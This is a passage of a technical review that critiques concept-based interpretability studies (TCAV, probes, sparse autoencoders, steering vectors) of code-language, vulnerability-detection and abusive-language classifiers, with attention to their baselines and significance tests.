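The three strategies also differed in how stable the scores were. For "comment", half of the runs were within about 0.25 of the median under the padded strategy and within about 0.5 under the average strategy, which is a very wide spread on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the average strategy's mean scores changed more smoothly from layer to layer. No concept's scores rose or fell steadily through the layers, although Marmello had expected them to, based on Kim and colleagues' work on images. In the code classifier, this may be partly because the frozen layers were never trained to build up evidence for a language.

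### Why stable scores failed the significance test

Marmello then applied a t-test and accepted only CAVs with a p-value below 0.0001. No CAV passed in either classifier, except for some under the average strategy. This result is surprising for "PHP function declaration", which had scored near 1 in every run.

The explanation is that Marmello's test compares the concept's scores with those of a random baseline. Kim and colleagues test whether a concept's scores differ from 0.5, and 30 scores near 1 would easily pass that test. Marmello's test comes from *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2022), which presents a text version of TCAV whose code Marmello adapted. Nejadgholi and colleagues compare each concept with a set of random tweets and use a threshold of 0.001. Marmello's appendix also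 gives 0.001, but the main text gives 0.0001.

Scores near 1 can fail such a test only if the baseline was also high. Suppose that all 30 concept scores were exactly 1 and that the 30 baseline scores had a mean of $m$. The test is hardest to pass when the baseline varies as much as possible, with every run scoring either 0 or 1. The t-statistic is then

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{29\,(1-m)}{m}}$$

A baseline mean of $m = 0.5$ gives $t = 5.4$, well above the 4.18 needed for a p-value of 0.0001. The test can fail only if $m$ is above about 0.62. For less variable baselines, $m$ must be higher still, above 0.8 if the standard deviation is 0.25. If the concept's scores were a little below 1, averaging 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold for $m$ would fall only slightly, to about 0.56.

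So either the random CAVs also tended to raise the PHP logit, or the test did not compare the scores that the thesis plots, for example because it pooled several layers or classes. The thesis doesn't report the baseline's scores, so we can't tell which. A high baseline is plausible. If Marmello used the same random set in all 30 runs, a chance lean towards PHP in that set could have affected every run. Nejadgholi and colleagues also found a baseline far from 0.5, with random tweets scoring 0.00 for every classifier. Their CAVs are averages of concept examples with nothing subtracted, so a random CAV points towards the average tweet, and moving inputs in that direction apparently made them look less abusive to the classifiers.

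The 30 scores near 1 show a very consistent effect on the PHP logit, although Marmello took the failed tests as a sign that the CAVs were meaningless. If the baseline was high, the tests failed because a random direction had a similar effect, which is a reason to doubt that the scores reflected function declarations. Passing the tests would not have settled this, since a placebo can pass too.

Marmello did not test a placebo concept or run a class-matched comparison, although the collected data would have allowed both. A random sample of the 28,391 PHP functions in CodeSearchNet could have served as the placebo.

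A class-matched comparison could use a CAV that contrasts the 982 PHP declarations in the concept sets with the 899 PHP comments. PHP functions without declarations could not serve as the contrast, because every function has one. Comparing declarations with comments would hold the language fixed, and both are short fragments, so length would matter less. It would test whether the classifier treats declarations as stronger evidence for PHP than comments. This is narrower than the original question, but the class direction would not affect the answer.

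### Checking a CAV token by token

Some CAVs passed the test under the average strategy, and Marmello examined these more closely by computing a concept sensitivity for each token in a text. A web tool displays these values as highlights. Marmello expected that if a CAV represented comments, tokens inside comments would have positive values and other tokens would have negative ones.

In the last layer, only the CLS token received a value. The architecture alone makes this inevitable, though Marmello attributes it to training that concentrates all information in CLS. In the RoBERTa code of MindNLP, a language-processing library, the classification network takes only the first position, CLS, as input. Every other token in the last layer therefore has a gradient of exactly zero, whatever the concept. The result suggests that the code works, as Marmello says, but it cannot show which part of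 a text carries the concept.

The last layer's TCAV scores have the same limitation. Under the padded strategy, only 768 of that layer's 393,216 entries affect the output, so the score doesn't reflect anything else the linear classifier learned. Under the average strategy, the CAV comes from the mean of all tokens, but the gradient applies only to CLS, whose activations may be quite different.

For "JavaScript function declaration" in the last layer, the five highest values all came from CLS tokens of JavaScript snippets. Marmello concludes that the CAV learned some relation to JavaScript, but a CAV that contained only the class direction could produce the same list.

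In lower layers, the highlighted tokens usually did not match the concept. The top five tokens for "comment" in layer 4 were a full stop, a closing brace, the word "finalize", a space and the end-of-text marker, none of which belonged to a comment. The word "The" at the start of a comment had a negative value. "Python function declaration" responded to the first token of a JavaScript snippet, and "path traversal" did not respond to a request that contained one.

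These mismatches are weaker evidence against the CAVs than they seem. A token's sensitivity measures how the logit changes as that token's activation moves along the CAV, not whether the token already shows the concept. If the classifier ignores comments, the sensitivities inside them could be small or negative even with a perfect CAV. One could check what the CAV represents by taking its dot product with each token's activation and seeing whether comment tokens rank highest.

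Even that check would have limits, because attention may spread concept information to other tokens. The CAVs also came from averages over many tokens, so they may not fit single tokens well. The token check therefore can't rule out that the CAVs represent the named concepts, though the thesis provides no positive evidence that they do.

### Keywords and sparse-autoencoder features

Marmello compared TCAV with two methods that score the words of an input. LIME deletes random words from a text, records how the prediction changes, and fits a linear model to the results. SHAP divides the prediction among the words using a game-theory rule for sharing a payoff between players.

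On single examples, both picked out keywords, such as "def" for Python. LIME also picked out "println", "void" and "public" for Java. Marmello then wrote a Python function with a variable named "end", a keyword in Ruby, and LIME identified that word as the only important evidence for Ruby. Changing the indentation from tabs to four spaces also shifted some predictions substantially. In one request to the attack classifier, the word "filename" was the main evidence for directory traversal, although the correct label was remote file inclusion. Removing the word changed the prediction to "other". In a doctoral dissertation, Gniewkowski also used an explainability audit to expose weaknesses in a language-model classifier of HTTP traffic.

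Independent evidence from Hugging Face shows that the code classifier can rely on very short clues. Given only ":=", the assignment operator in Go, it returns the label Go with a score of 0.9998. This shortcut can fail because Python 3.8 introduced the same operator, according to OpenVINO's documentation.

These results make the first reading of the near-1 scores more plausible. A Python function declaration contains "def", and "def" influences the prediction, so the model may use part of a declaration as evidence, even though the TCAV score could not have shown this.

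The keywords were much less prominent when Marmello averaged the word scores over 360 snippets, 60 per language. The top words for Java included "rgbs" and "double", and "double" appeared only once in the sample. Marmello concludes that LIME and SHAP cannot describe a model's overall behaviour. But the keywords ranked lower partly because of the averaging. A word that occurs once keeps its full score, whereas a keyword's score is averaged over many snippets, including those with plenty of other evidence. Setting a minimum number of occurrences would have made the comparison fairer for the code classifier.

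As a third alternative, Marmello trained sparse autoencoders on the higher layers of both models. One feature in layer 4 of the code classifier had an average activation of 1.31 on Ruby code, compared with 0.23 for the next strongest, but it responded to so many tokens that Marmello found it hard to interpret. A feature that is active throughout Ruby code may be another form of the class direction, and ranking features by their average activation per class is likely to put such features first. A feature in the attack classifier was easier to name because the tokens that activated it clearly belonged to cross-site scripting, an attack that inserts scripts into web pages.

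Marmello also filtered features by how specific they were to particular tokens. In the code classifier, this found keywords such as "func", "def", "protected" and "public". In the attack classifier, tokens from SQL injection, an attack on databases, appeared consistently from layer 8 onwards but were absent in layers 6 and 7.

To test whether such features matter, Marmello selected four, deleted the 50 tokens most associated with each from the inputs, and counted how many predictions changed. According to the thesis, deleting these tokens changed more predictions than deleting random ones did.

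This is better evidence of use than a TCAV score, because it measures what happens to actual predictions. But Marmello deleted words from the text and left the features in place, so the result shows that the classifier depends on the tokens and gives little evidence about the features. The feature names are also doubtful. Marmello chose one feature because it responded to "throw" and "raise", but its tokens also included "end" and "def", and deleting them had a large effect on Ruby. That effect could have been predicted from the keyword results, without a sparse autoencoder. In the attack classifier, a feature chosen for the numbers "01" to "08" also responded to "boot", "echo" and "src".

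Random deletion is also a weak baseline, because many tokens in code are spaces, brackets or variable names. Deleting any list of common keywords should do more damage. A stricter baseline would delete equally frequent keywords that the feature does not respond to. In the attack classifier, even random deletions severely reduced the predictions of "information disclosure", so changes in that class are hard to attribute to a feature.

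### How far the case against TCAV goes

Marmello ranks sparse autoencoders as the most effective method and TCAV as ineffective, but it judged them by different standards. TCAV concepts had to pass a strict significance test and match the highlighted tokens, while sparse-autoencoder features had to change more predictions than random deletions did. Marmello never applied the deletion test to the TCAV concepts. Removing declarations from PHP functions and measuring the drop in the PHP logit would have directly tested the near-1 scores.

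The "path traversal" result is the best candidate for a real failure of TCAV. The token "../" ranked second among all tokens in SHAP's averages for the directory traversal class, so the classifier seems to use the pattern at least sometimes, and TCAV did not detect it. But the concept set had only about 50 short fragments, and the classifier was trained on complete requests. If it does not recognise an isolated fragment as an attack, neither the concept nor the class direction would produce a high score. The overlapping labels and the chatbot-written test requests add uncertainty.

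Nejadgholi and colleagues also tried linear classifiers on text, but their results depended so strongly on the choice of random examples that they could not reproduce them. Averaging the CLS activations of a few concept examples instead gave more stable scores, so language itself may not be the cause of the instability. Marmello adapted their code but returned to linear classifiers and included the activations of all tokens, which greatly increased the number of dimensions under the truncated and padded strategies.

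Nejadgholi and colleagues obtained informative scores from RoBERTa, the same type of model, with their version of TCAV. Two classifiers trained to detect abuse on data collected before the pandemic scored 0.92 and 0.96 for openly abusive tweets against Asian people. Both scored 0.00 for implicit abuse from another dataset, such as tweets that call COVID-19 the "wuhanvirus". They also failed to detect much more of the implicit abuse than of the open abuse. TCAV can therefore separate concepts in a language model, although here the scores may only reflect which examples the classifier already recognised as abusive.

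## Concepts inside models that detect vulnerable code

Marmello's scores near 1 were for concepts that occur in only one language. Detectors of vulnerable code allow a fairer test, because a type cast or an array access can occur in both vulnerable and safe code. Ferretti and Saletta (2022) adapted TCAV to two such detectors in *Do Neural Transformers Learn Human-Defined Concepts?*. The concept "cast to integer" scored 1.0 for one of them.

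### Two detectors and five concepts

Both detectors are copies of CuBERT, a 24-layer version of BERT for source code. Each is fine-tuned to detect one type of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws. The two types are division by zero (CWE-369) and memory allocation with an excessive size (CWE-789), for example when a program reserves as much memory as a user asks for.

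The training data came from the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of Java programs that contains flawed methods and non-flawed counterparts for each weakness. Ferretti and Saletta used the flawed methods as vulnerable examples and the non-flawed methods for every weakness except CWE-369 and CWE-789 as safe examples. The CWE-789 detector therefore never had to distinguish a dangerous allocation from a safe one. It could have reached high accuracy by recognising the kind of program Juliet uses to demonstrate memory allocation, in which case its class direction would mostly reflect the topic of the code.

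Ferretti and Saletta expected two of their five concepts to be relevant to a security expert: a cast to integer, and at least 12 square brackets, which suggests many array accesses. They expected two others to be unrelated to the flaws: a cyclomatic complexity above 10, which means many branches and loops, and "many-to-many", which covers methods that take and return arrays. The fifth concept used random labels.

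For each layer, Ferretti and Saletta joined the activations of all 512 token positions into one vector of 524,288 numbers and trained a linear support vector machine to separate methods with the concept from methods without it. Its accuracy was about 91% for complexity in every layer, between 80% and 90% for casts, and about 50% for the random labels. Judging by the last figure, they measured accuracy on new examples, so the four real concepts are decodable. For the rest of the study, they used the layer with the best accuracy for each concept.

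### A score without a gradient

To compute a score, they took 100 methods that were vulnerable and that the detector had classified correctly. They then counted how many fell on the concept's side of the linear boundary:

$$S_C = \frac{|\{x \in X_v : d_C(h(x)) > 0\}|}{|X_v|}$$

Here $X_v$ is the sample of vulnerable methods and $d_C$ is the signed distance from the boundary. Ferretti and Saletta call this a sensitivity and derive it from TCAV, but the formula contains neither a gradient nor the detector's output. The detector's prediction is used only to choose the sample. The score therefore estimates how many vulnerable methods contain the concept, and counting casts with a parser would give about the same number without a neural network.

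Casts scored 1.0 for CWE-789 and 0.95 for CWE-369, while many-to-many scored 0.26 and 0.15. Ferretti and Saletta conclude that a cast has a much stronger positive effect on the decision. But common concepts score higher on this measure than rare ones, even if the detector ignores the common ones and relies heavily on the rare ones when they occur.

The random concept scored 0.49 and 0.51, which the paper describes as no influence, but that doesn't make 0.5 a neutral point for the other concepts. The 0.58 for complexity in the CWE-789 detector could be high or low, depending on how many safe methods are equally complex. The same score computed on safe methods would be a more useful baseline, but the paper gives scores only for the vulnerable class.

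In the published peer review of *Do Neural Transformers Learn Human-Defined Concepts?*, a reviewer asked for more baselines and ablations. Ferretti and Saletta then added the random concept, which uses random labels, but declined the ablations because their measures concern whole layers, which they could not cleanly remove. An ablation could instead remove only the concept's direction from a layer, as Kumar and colleagues did with their probes.

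### How often casts and flaws occur together

Ferretti and Saletta do not report how many vulnerable and safe methods contain each concept. For each concept, they drew equal numbers of methods with and without it, but they do not mention balancing vulnerable and safe methods within those groups. The counts matter because very different datasets could produce the same score.

Suppose a dataset has 100 vulnerable and 900 safe methods, and 95 of the vulnerable ones contain a cast. If 180 of the safe methods also contain one, about 35% of the methods with casts are vulnerable, compared with 0.7% of those without. A difference-of-means CAV for "cast" would include the class direction with a weight of 0.34. If 855 of the safe methods contain a cast instead, 10% of the methods are vulnerable with or without a cast, so casts are useless for detecting the flaw and the weight is zero. With a perfect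 linear classifier, the score is 0.95 in both datasets.

A score of 1.0 is also higher than the linear classifier's accuracy would suggest. If the classifier is right about 90% of the time, and its errors do not depend on the vulnerable label, it should miss about ten casts in 100 methods that all contain one. The chance of missing none is about 0.00003. So it must be unusually accurate on vulnerable methods, or its boundary must favour classifying them as containing a cast. This could be because the vulnerable methods are very similar to one another, because some come from the classifier's training set, or because its direction partly represents the flaw.

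If every vulnerable method really contains a cast, there are no class-matched negatives to choose from, as with PHP's opening tag.

### Programs evolved along the concept direction

Ferretti and Saletta treat these scores as a benchmark and put more weight on another test, which does use the detectors' predictions. An evolutionary algorithm generates Java methods by selecting rules from a simplified grammar. It feeds each method to the detector and uses the signed distance from the concept's boundary as the method's fitness. The algorithm evolves a population of 200 methods over 12 generations through recombination and mutation, with fitter methods more likely to pass on their rules.

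For each concept, one run maximised the concept signal in programs without a deliberate flaw, which Ferretti and Saletta assume to be safe. Another run minimised the signal in programs whose grammar always inserted the flaw. Each run produced about 2,200 distinct programs. Ferretti and Saletta split these into halves with weaker and stronger concept signals, and measured the detector's accuracy on each half.

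The table converts their accuracies into the share of programs that the detector classified as vulnerable. Arrows point from the half with the weaker signal to the half with the stronger signal.

| Detector | Concept | Score | Programs without inserted flaw | Programs with inserted flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-789 | Cast to integer | 1.0 | 0.2 → 0.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| CWE-789 | Square brackets | 0.74 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
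| CWE-789 | Complexity | 0.58 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| CWE-789 | Many-to-many | 0.26 | 0.3 → 0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| CWE-369 | Cast to integer | 0.95 | 0.4 → 0.7 | about 0 → 0.2 |
| CWE-369 | Square brackets | 0.84 | 0.4 → 0.6 | about 0 → 0.2 |
| CWE-369 | Complexity | 0.82 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| CWE-369 | Many-to-many | 0.15 | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.1 → 0.3 |

For CWE-369, the two tests agree on casts and brackets, which scored high and pushed predictions towards "vulnerable". They disagree on complexity, which scored 0.82 but did not affect predictions, and on many-to-many, which scored lowest but shifted predictions as much as casts did.

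For CWE-789, the results conflict almost completely with the scores. A stronger cast signal made the detector less likely to classify a program as vulnerable, even though casts scored 1.0. Only many-to-many, which had the lowest score, made that classification more likely. The changes for brackets and complexity may be close to zero, since the paper rounds to one decimal place. Ferretti and Saletta call the many-to-many result an anomaly that deserves further investigation, but do not discuss the conflicting result for casts.

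The CWE-789 detector classified every program with the inserted flaw as vulnerable, so weakening the concepts had no effect. The algorithm could not weaken the cast signal enough to move any program in that run to the "no cast" side of the boundary. Either the inserted lines contain a cast, or the linear classifier responds to the flaw as if it were one. Either possibility would help explain the score of 1.0 even if the detector does not use casts.

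The CWE-369 detector has a different problem in that it evidently does not recognise division by zero in evolved code. For three of the four concepts, it classified programs with the inserted flaw as vulnerable less often than programs without it. For complexity, the rates were equal. This is consistent with the detector never having seen safe counterparts of the flaw in training, but another possible reason is that evolved programs look unlike anything in Juliet.

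### What evolution can show about concept use

The evolved programs are real inputs that pass through the whole detector, so the test covers larger changes than a gradient does. For CWE-369, the test gives some evidence that predictions change along the directions for casts, brackets and many-to-many.

It gives much less evidence that the named concepts cause those changes. The algorithm favors programs whose activations are far from a boundary, so it will favor any change that moves the activations in the right direction. For example, longer methods usually have more brackets and branches, and a linear classifier can easily detect length from the joined activations of all 512 positions. Ferretti and Saletta do not report how many casts or brackets the evolved programs contain, although a parser could count them. They describe the programs as syntactically correct but semantically meaningless,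 and many may not compile.

The evolved runs also lack a baseline, since the results cover only the four real concepts. Evolving programs along the random concept's direction would show how much predictions change when the algorithm optimises something arbitrary. Evolving them along the class direction would show whether the "cast" direction has any effect distinct from that of the "vulnerable" direction.

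The method is more convincing as a way to find programs that detectors misclassify, because it produced many of them. Testing whether the detectors use casts would require smaller edits, such as removing the cast from a real vulnerable method while keeping the flaw. Counterfactual pairs similarly change one concept in a natural-language text.

### Pairs of vulnerable and fixed code

Security patches provide ready-made pairs, because each consists of a vulnerable function and its corrected version. Subtracting the average activation of the fixed functions from that of the vulnerable ones is the same as averaging the differences within pairs:

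$$v_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h(x_i^{\text{vulnerable}}) - h(x_i^{\text{fixed}})\big)$$

Any contribution that is identical in both activations of a pair cancels. Since the two versions share a language, a project and a task, most of the topic's contribution should cancel, even if nobody has labelled the topic. The concept here is vulnerability itself, so these designs can show how much of a "vulnerability" direction remains when the task is held constant, but not whether a detector uses casts.

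In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) trained a linear probe for each of five open-weight language models on pairs of Python functions covering four types of weakness, including SQL injection. No project had code in both the training and evaluation sets, so the probes could not benefit from having seen the same project. Their accuracy was 72–77% on 152 held-out functions.

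Wiryadi then tested the probes on 234 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of types absent from training, measuring how often a probe scored the vulnerable function higher than its fixed version. Chance is 50%. On the 147 vulnerabilities that developers had fixed by changing a single function, the rate was 61–67%, significantly above chance for all five models. On 169 vulnerabilities of types included in training, it was 65–80%, although that set also included fixes that changed several functions.

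These rates are well below the accuracies of about 90% that Ferretti and Saletta reported. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but one would expect lower rates when topic no longer helps. Some signal transfers to new types of weakness, which suggests that the probes learned more than the signs of four particular flaws.

Pairing each vulnerable function with its fixed version does not control for what fixes typically add. Many fixes insert a check, which makes the function longer. The selected probes use the maximum of each activation value over the tokens, or over short windows of tokens, and extra tokens tend to raise these maximums. A probe could therefore get more than half its comparisons right by scoring shorter functions as more vulnerable. Wiryadi reports no baseline that uses length alone.

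Wiryadi also tested whether the same models used the information that probes decoded from their activations. When asked whether a function was vulnerable, the models gave the same answer for both versions in 72–97% of pairs. Ranking the two versions by the probability of "yes" gave the correct order in only 34–58% of pairs. So the activations contained information that the models mostly did not use in their answers, though the probes' advantage over step-by-step prompting was statistically significant for only one model.

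### Security vectors and steering

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, used an even tighter comparison. They asked a language model to choose between a secure and an insecure snippet, marked (A) and (B). They then appended each answer in turn and recorded the activation at that point, so the two inputs differed only in the answer letter. They also varied the order of the snippets so that the letter's effect would cancel on average. The security vector is the mean difference between the activations for secure and insecure choices.

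In five models, separately computed vectors for Python, C++ and Java had cosine similarities of 0.85–0.95 between Python and C++ and 0.58–0.88 between Python and Java. We would expect similarity across languages if the vectors represented a general concept. But all three vectors come from the same synthetic dataset, so a shared style of secure and insecure examples may contribute to the similarity.

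The vector might also represent code quality in general. To check this, Wendlinger and colleagues built a vector for functional correctness from working and deliberately broken programs. Its similarity to the Python security vector was 0.02 and 0.09 in two general-purpose models, but 0.44 in DeepSeek-Coder. The evidence that the vector represents security specifically is therefore weaker in DeepSeek-Coder than in the other two models.

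They next added or subtracted the Python vector at a middle layer while the models completed code. The table gives the percentage of completions that passed both functional and security tests, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 31.6 | 33.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 52.9 |
| Mistral | 37.1 | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47.3 | 52.8 | 60.3 |
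| Code Llama | 42.9 | 42.1 | 48.2 |
| StarCoder2 | 42.2 | 45.5 | 46.4 |

In Mistral and DeepSeek-Coder, adding and subtracting the vector had clear and opposite effects, which a general disturbance of the activations would not explain. In Llama 3.1 and Code Llama, subtracting the vector did not reduce the percentage. Even where steering works, it shows that the vector affects the code a model writes, but not which property of the examples the vector represents. In one of the paper's pairs, for instance, the secure snippet also uses a different library and prints the result separately.

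Another experiment in the same paper lacks this protection. Wendlinger and colleagues tested whether activations distinguish four types of vulnerability, such as unsafe `eval()` calls and memory errors, using only the insecure snippets. A linear classifier reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.72 in layer 14 of Llama 3.1. But snippets with different flaws also perform different tasks and call different functions, so the classifier could separate them by those differences without any concept of vulnerability.

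In *Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) intervened on individual neurons in three language models, using 1,500 malicious and 1,500 benign Python packages. Strengthening neurons that supported detection and weakening those that opposed it could improve accuracy, while doing the reverse pushed predictions towards a single class. This is good evidence that the neurons affect the decision, but intervening on neurons that represented only the final classification could have the same effect.

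### Discovered concepts and edits that preserve meaning

Clustering a model's activations avoids having to choose a concept set, which might contain mostly examples of one class. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called CoCoA, which sorts a code model's token activations into 350 clusters. Another language model then names each cluster based on its tokens and the lines in which they occur. Some clusters contain tokens with the same role in the code, such as comparison operators, while others contain tokens that share only a surface feature, such as variable names ending in "1".

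To see which clusters depend on surface features, Sharma and colleagues made edits to the code that were meant to preserve its meaning, then clustered it again. They matched old and new clusters one to one and computed each pair's overlap, which is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of tokens in either cluster. Their Cluster Sensitivity Index is 1 minus the average overlap, so 0 means nothing changed. The index was 0.32 for renaming identifiers, 0.42 for inserting statements that do nothing, and 0.47 for shuffling statements. Shuffling statements often changes what a program does, so the last result may partly reflect a change in meaning.

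They report an average of 0.288 and conclude that the clusters are robust to superficial changes. That average matches their published values only if it includes three comparisons with fine-tuned models, which are not edits to the code. Without them, the average is 0.31. The index is exactly 0 for two of the three comparisons, including the one with a model fine-tuned to classify programming languages. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the same fine-tuning reduced the share of clusters with a common substring from 21.7% to 3.4%.

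Even 0.31 has no clear interpretation without a baseline. The clustering algorithm, k-means, can produce different clusters from different random starting points, and Sharma and colleagues do not report how much the clusters change when the code stays the same. If that figure were close to 0.3, renaming would have had almost no effect, but if it were close to zero, the clusters would depend considerably on the names programmers choose.

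Even if the clusters were stable, the classifier might not use them. Sharma and colleagues address this by finding the tokens that mattered most for a prediction and looking up their clusters. In the language classifier, one important "<" belonged to a cluster of PHP opening tags, not to one of comparison operators. Human judges found the top token sufficient to explain the prediction in 24.3% of cases, and the cluster helped in another 37.0%. But the judges also saw an explanation from a language model that had been told the correct programming language, so their ratings measure how plausible the explanations are. The PHP cluster also shows that discovered concepts can be class-specific, like Marmello's function declarations.

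## Sentiment and emotion in abusive-language classifiers

No program can settle whether a sentence is insulting in the way a parser can check whether a Java method contains a cast. Everyday concepts are vague, and some overlap with the class that a classifier predicts. A group at the National Research Council Canada ran into both problems in three studies of abusive-language classifiers from 2022 and 2023. These studies remain the most developed use of TCAV on text. All the classifiers were fine-tuned RoBERTa models, so the results describe an older generation of moderation tools.

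### Open and implicit abuse

In the first study, whose code Marmello adapted, Nejadgholi and colleagues found high scores for openly abusive tweets and scores of zero for some kinds of implicit abuse. Another of their concepts, "generic hate", is more informative about class separation. It consisted of 100 tweets from the "hateful" category of a Twitter dataset, and the classifier trained on that dataset treated this category as part of its abusive class. Because all the examples came from one class and had no narrower theme, the concept serves almost as a control.

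It scored 0.60 for that classifier and 0.75 for one trained on Wikipedia comments, both significantly above the baseline of random tweets. It scored 0.00 for a classifier trained only to detect hostility towards East Asia. The scores varied with what each classifier had learned to detect, as expected if they mostly reflected the class.

Nejadgholi and colleagues also used the scores to choose training data. To measure how explicit a new tweet was, they averaged its activation with those of two openly abusive tweets and checked how far the TCAV score fell. They then added the 3,000 least explicit tweets from a COVID-19 dataset to the Wikipedia classifier's training data. Its F1 score on new tweets from that dataset rose from 0.27 to 0.61, compared with 0.54 when they added 4,000 tweets chosen for low classification confidence. This result is useful even if the score measures only how abusive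 the classifier already rates a text.

### Five levels of sentiment

The second study, *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022), examined one concept, sentiment, in much more detail. It used a public toxicity classifier trained on 1.8 million comments from news websites, which gives separate outputs for general toxicity and for several subtypes, such as insults and threats. The developers had trained the classifier to reduce bias against identity groups, and the study tested whether it still used sentiment differently for different groups.

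The researchers wrote their concept examples instead of collecting them. They took 100 adjectives for each of five levels of sentiment from a lexicon that rates words from very negative to very positive, and inserted them into the template "They are ___". They also used two control concepts. Profane words in the same template should score high for at least some labels, and random tweets should score low for all of them.

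The researchers computed 100 CAVs for each concept, averaging the CLS activations of 50 randomly chosen examples for each CAV and using no negative set. They scored every CAV on 1,000 random tweets. The table gives the mean scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Label | Very negative | Negative | Neutral to very positive | Profanity | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.87 (0.04) | 0.47 (0.26) | 0 | 0.88 (0.02) | 0 |
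| Insult | 0.92 (0.02) | 0.77 (0.14) | 0 | 0.89 (0.02) | 0 |
| Obscene | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 (0.10) | 0 |
| Sexually explicit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 (0.18) | 0 |
| Identity attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 (0.03) | 0 |
| Threat | 0.01 (0.03) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the classifier has learned negative sentiment as a coherent and important feature of toxicity and insults.

The controls rule out several other explanations. Neutral and positive adjectives scored zero in the same template, so the sentence form cannot have produced the high scores. Random tweets also scored zero, so not every direction raises the toxicity logit. Profanity scored high for "obscene", where sentiment scored zero, so the method could detect an effect on that label. The contrast between "insult" and "obscene" shows that the very negative CAV is more specific than a direction towards toxic text in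 general. None of the controls can show whether it differs from a direction towards insults.

The researchers scored random tweets instead of toxic comments, so the frequency of the concept within the class cannot affect the count, as it can in Ferretti and Saletta's score. The scores also show that the direction pushes ordinary text towards the label, not only text that already contains insults. But the choice of scoring texts has no effect on the CAV. If the CAV contains the class direction, it will raise the toxicity logit of random tweets too. The group had already found in its first study that the choice of scoring texts made little difference.

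### What a score of zero means here

Because these CAVs have no negative set, zero does not mean that the concept has no effect. If $\mu_C$ is the mean activation of the concept examples and $\mu_N$ that of random tweets, the sensitivity to the CAV has two parts:

$$\nabla g_k \cdot \mu_C = \nabla g_k \cdot \mu_N + \nabla g_k \cdot (\mu_C - \mu_N)$$

The first part is the same for every concept, and the random-tweet control shows that it is almost never positive. A concept therefore scores above zero only if the second part, its own contribution, is large enough to outweigh the first, so a weak effect in favour of toxicity would still score zero.

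Nejadgholi and colleagues also ran a check that avoids this problem. They appended the concept sentences to random tweets and measured how much the predicted probability of toxicity changed. Very negative sentences raised it by 0.22 on average and negative ones by 0.12, while neutral and positive ones changed it by 0.01 or less. This is stronger evidence than the TCAV scores that the classifier uses sentiment.

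They then mixed the very negative and very positive adjectives into one concept. Sentences from the mixture raised the probability of toxicity by 0.11, almost as much as the negative ones did, but the TCAV score was only 0.01, compared with 0.47 for the negative adjectives. They conclude that TCAV, unlike the change in probability, detects whether a concept is coherent. A simpler explanation is that the mixture's CAV averages the two groups of words and points halfway between them. Positive words may lower the logit considerably even when the probability is already close to zero and can hardly fall further. The low score is therefore compatible with a classifier that responds very consistently to the negative adjectives.

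### The same adjectives with different subjects

Nejadgholi and colleagues next replaced "They" with other subjects. The table shows the mean scores for the toxicity label.

| Subject | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These things | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disabled people | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
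| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The paper concludes that some identity terms outweigh sentiment, so even praise of these groups pushes a text towards the toxicity label. The correct labels cannot explain this, because a sentence that calls Black people wonderful isn't toxic. Testing a concept with examples from outside the class it is suspected of representing is a good way to expose a real bias.

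In the row for "These things", the adjectives express the same sentiment about things as they do about people, but the score falls from 0.93 to zero. So the classifier responds to negative sentiment about people, which is very close to an insult, rather than to negative sentiment in general.

### Necessary and sufficient concepts

*Cause and Effect* (Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili, 2021) argues that a TCAV score captures only a correlation between concept and output. It defines more specific relations using two sets, the set $C$ of inputs that contain the concept and the set $T$ of inputs that the network assigns to the class.

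- The concept is **globally necessary** if $T \subseteq C$, so every input assigned to the class contains it.
- The concept is **globally sufficient** if $C \subseteq T$, so every input that contains it is assigned to the class.

Few concepts are strictly necessary or sufficient for a class. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) gives graded versions of both conditions. Sufficiency is $P(T \mid C)$, the share of inputs with the concept that the network assigns to the class, and necessity is $P(C \mid T)$, the share of inputs assigned to the class that have the concept. If 100 texts have negative emotion, and a classifier flags 80 texts as abusive, including 60 of those 100, then the sufficiency of negative emotion is 60/100 = 0.6 and its necessity is 60/80 = 0.75.

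These shares depend on the dataset. If nearly all its texts with negative emotion are abusive, even a perfect classifier will show high sufficiency. Interventions avoid this by changing the input. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) replaced parts of hateful sentences with text from a language model fine-tuned on neutral examples. A word is necessary if replacing it usually changes the prediction, and sufficient if the prediction usually stays the same when other words are replaced.

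In one hate speech classifier, the word "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 0.81 when measured on hateful sentences, and "women" only 0.29. Consistent with these scores, the classifier wrongly flagged 78% of neutral or positive statements about Muslims, compared with 2% of those about women.

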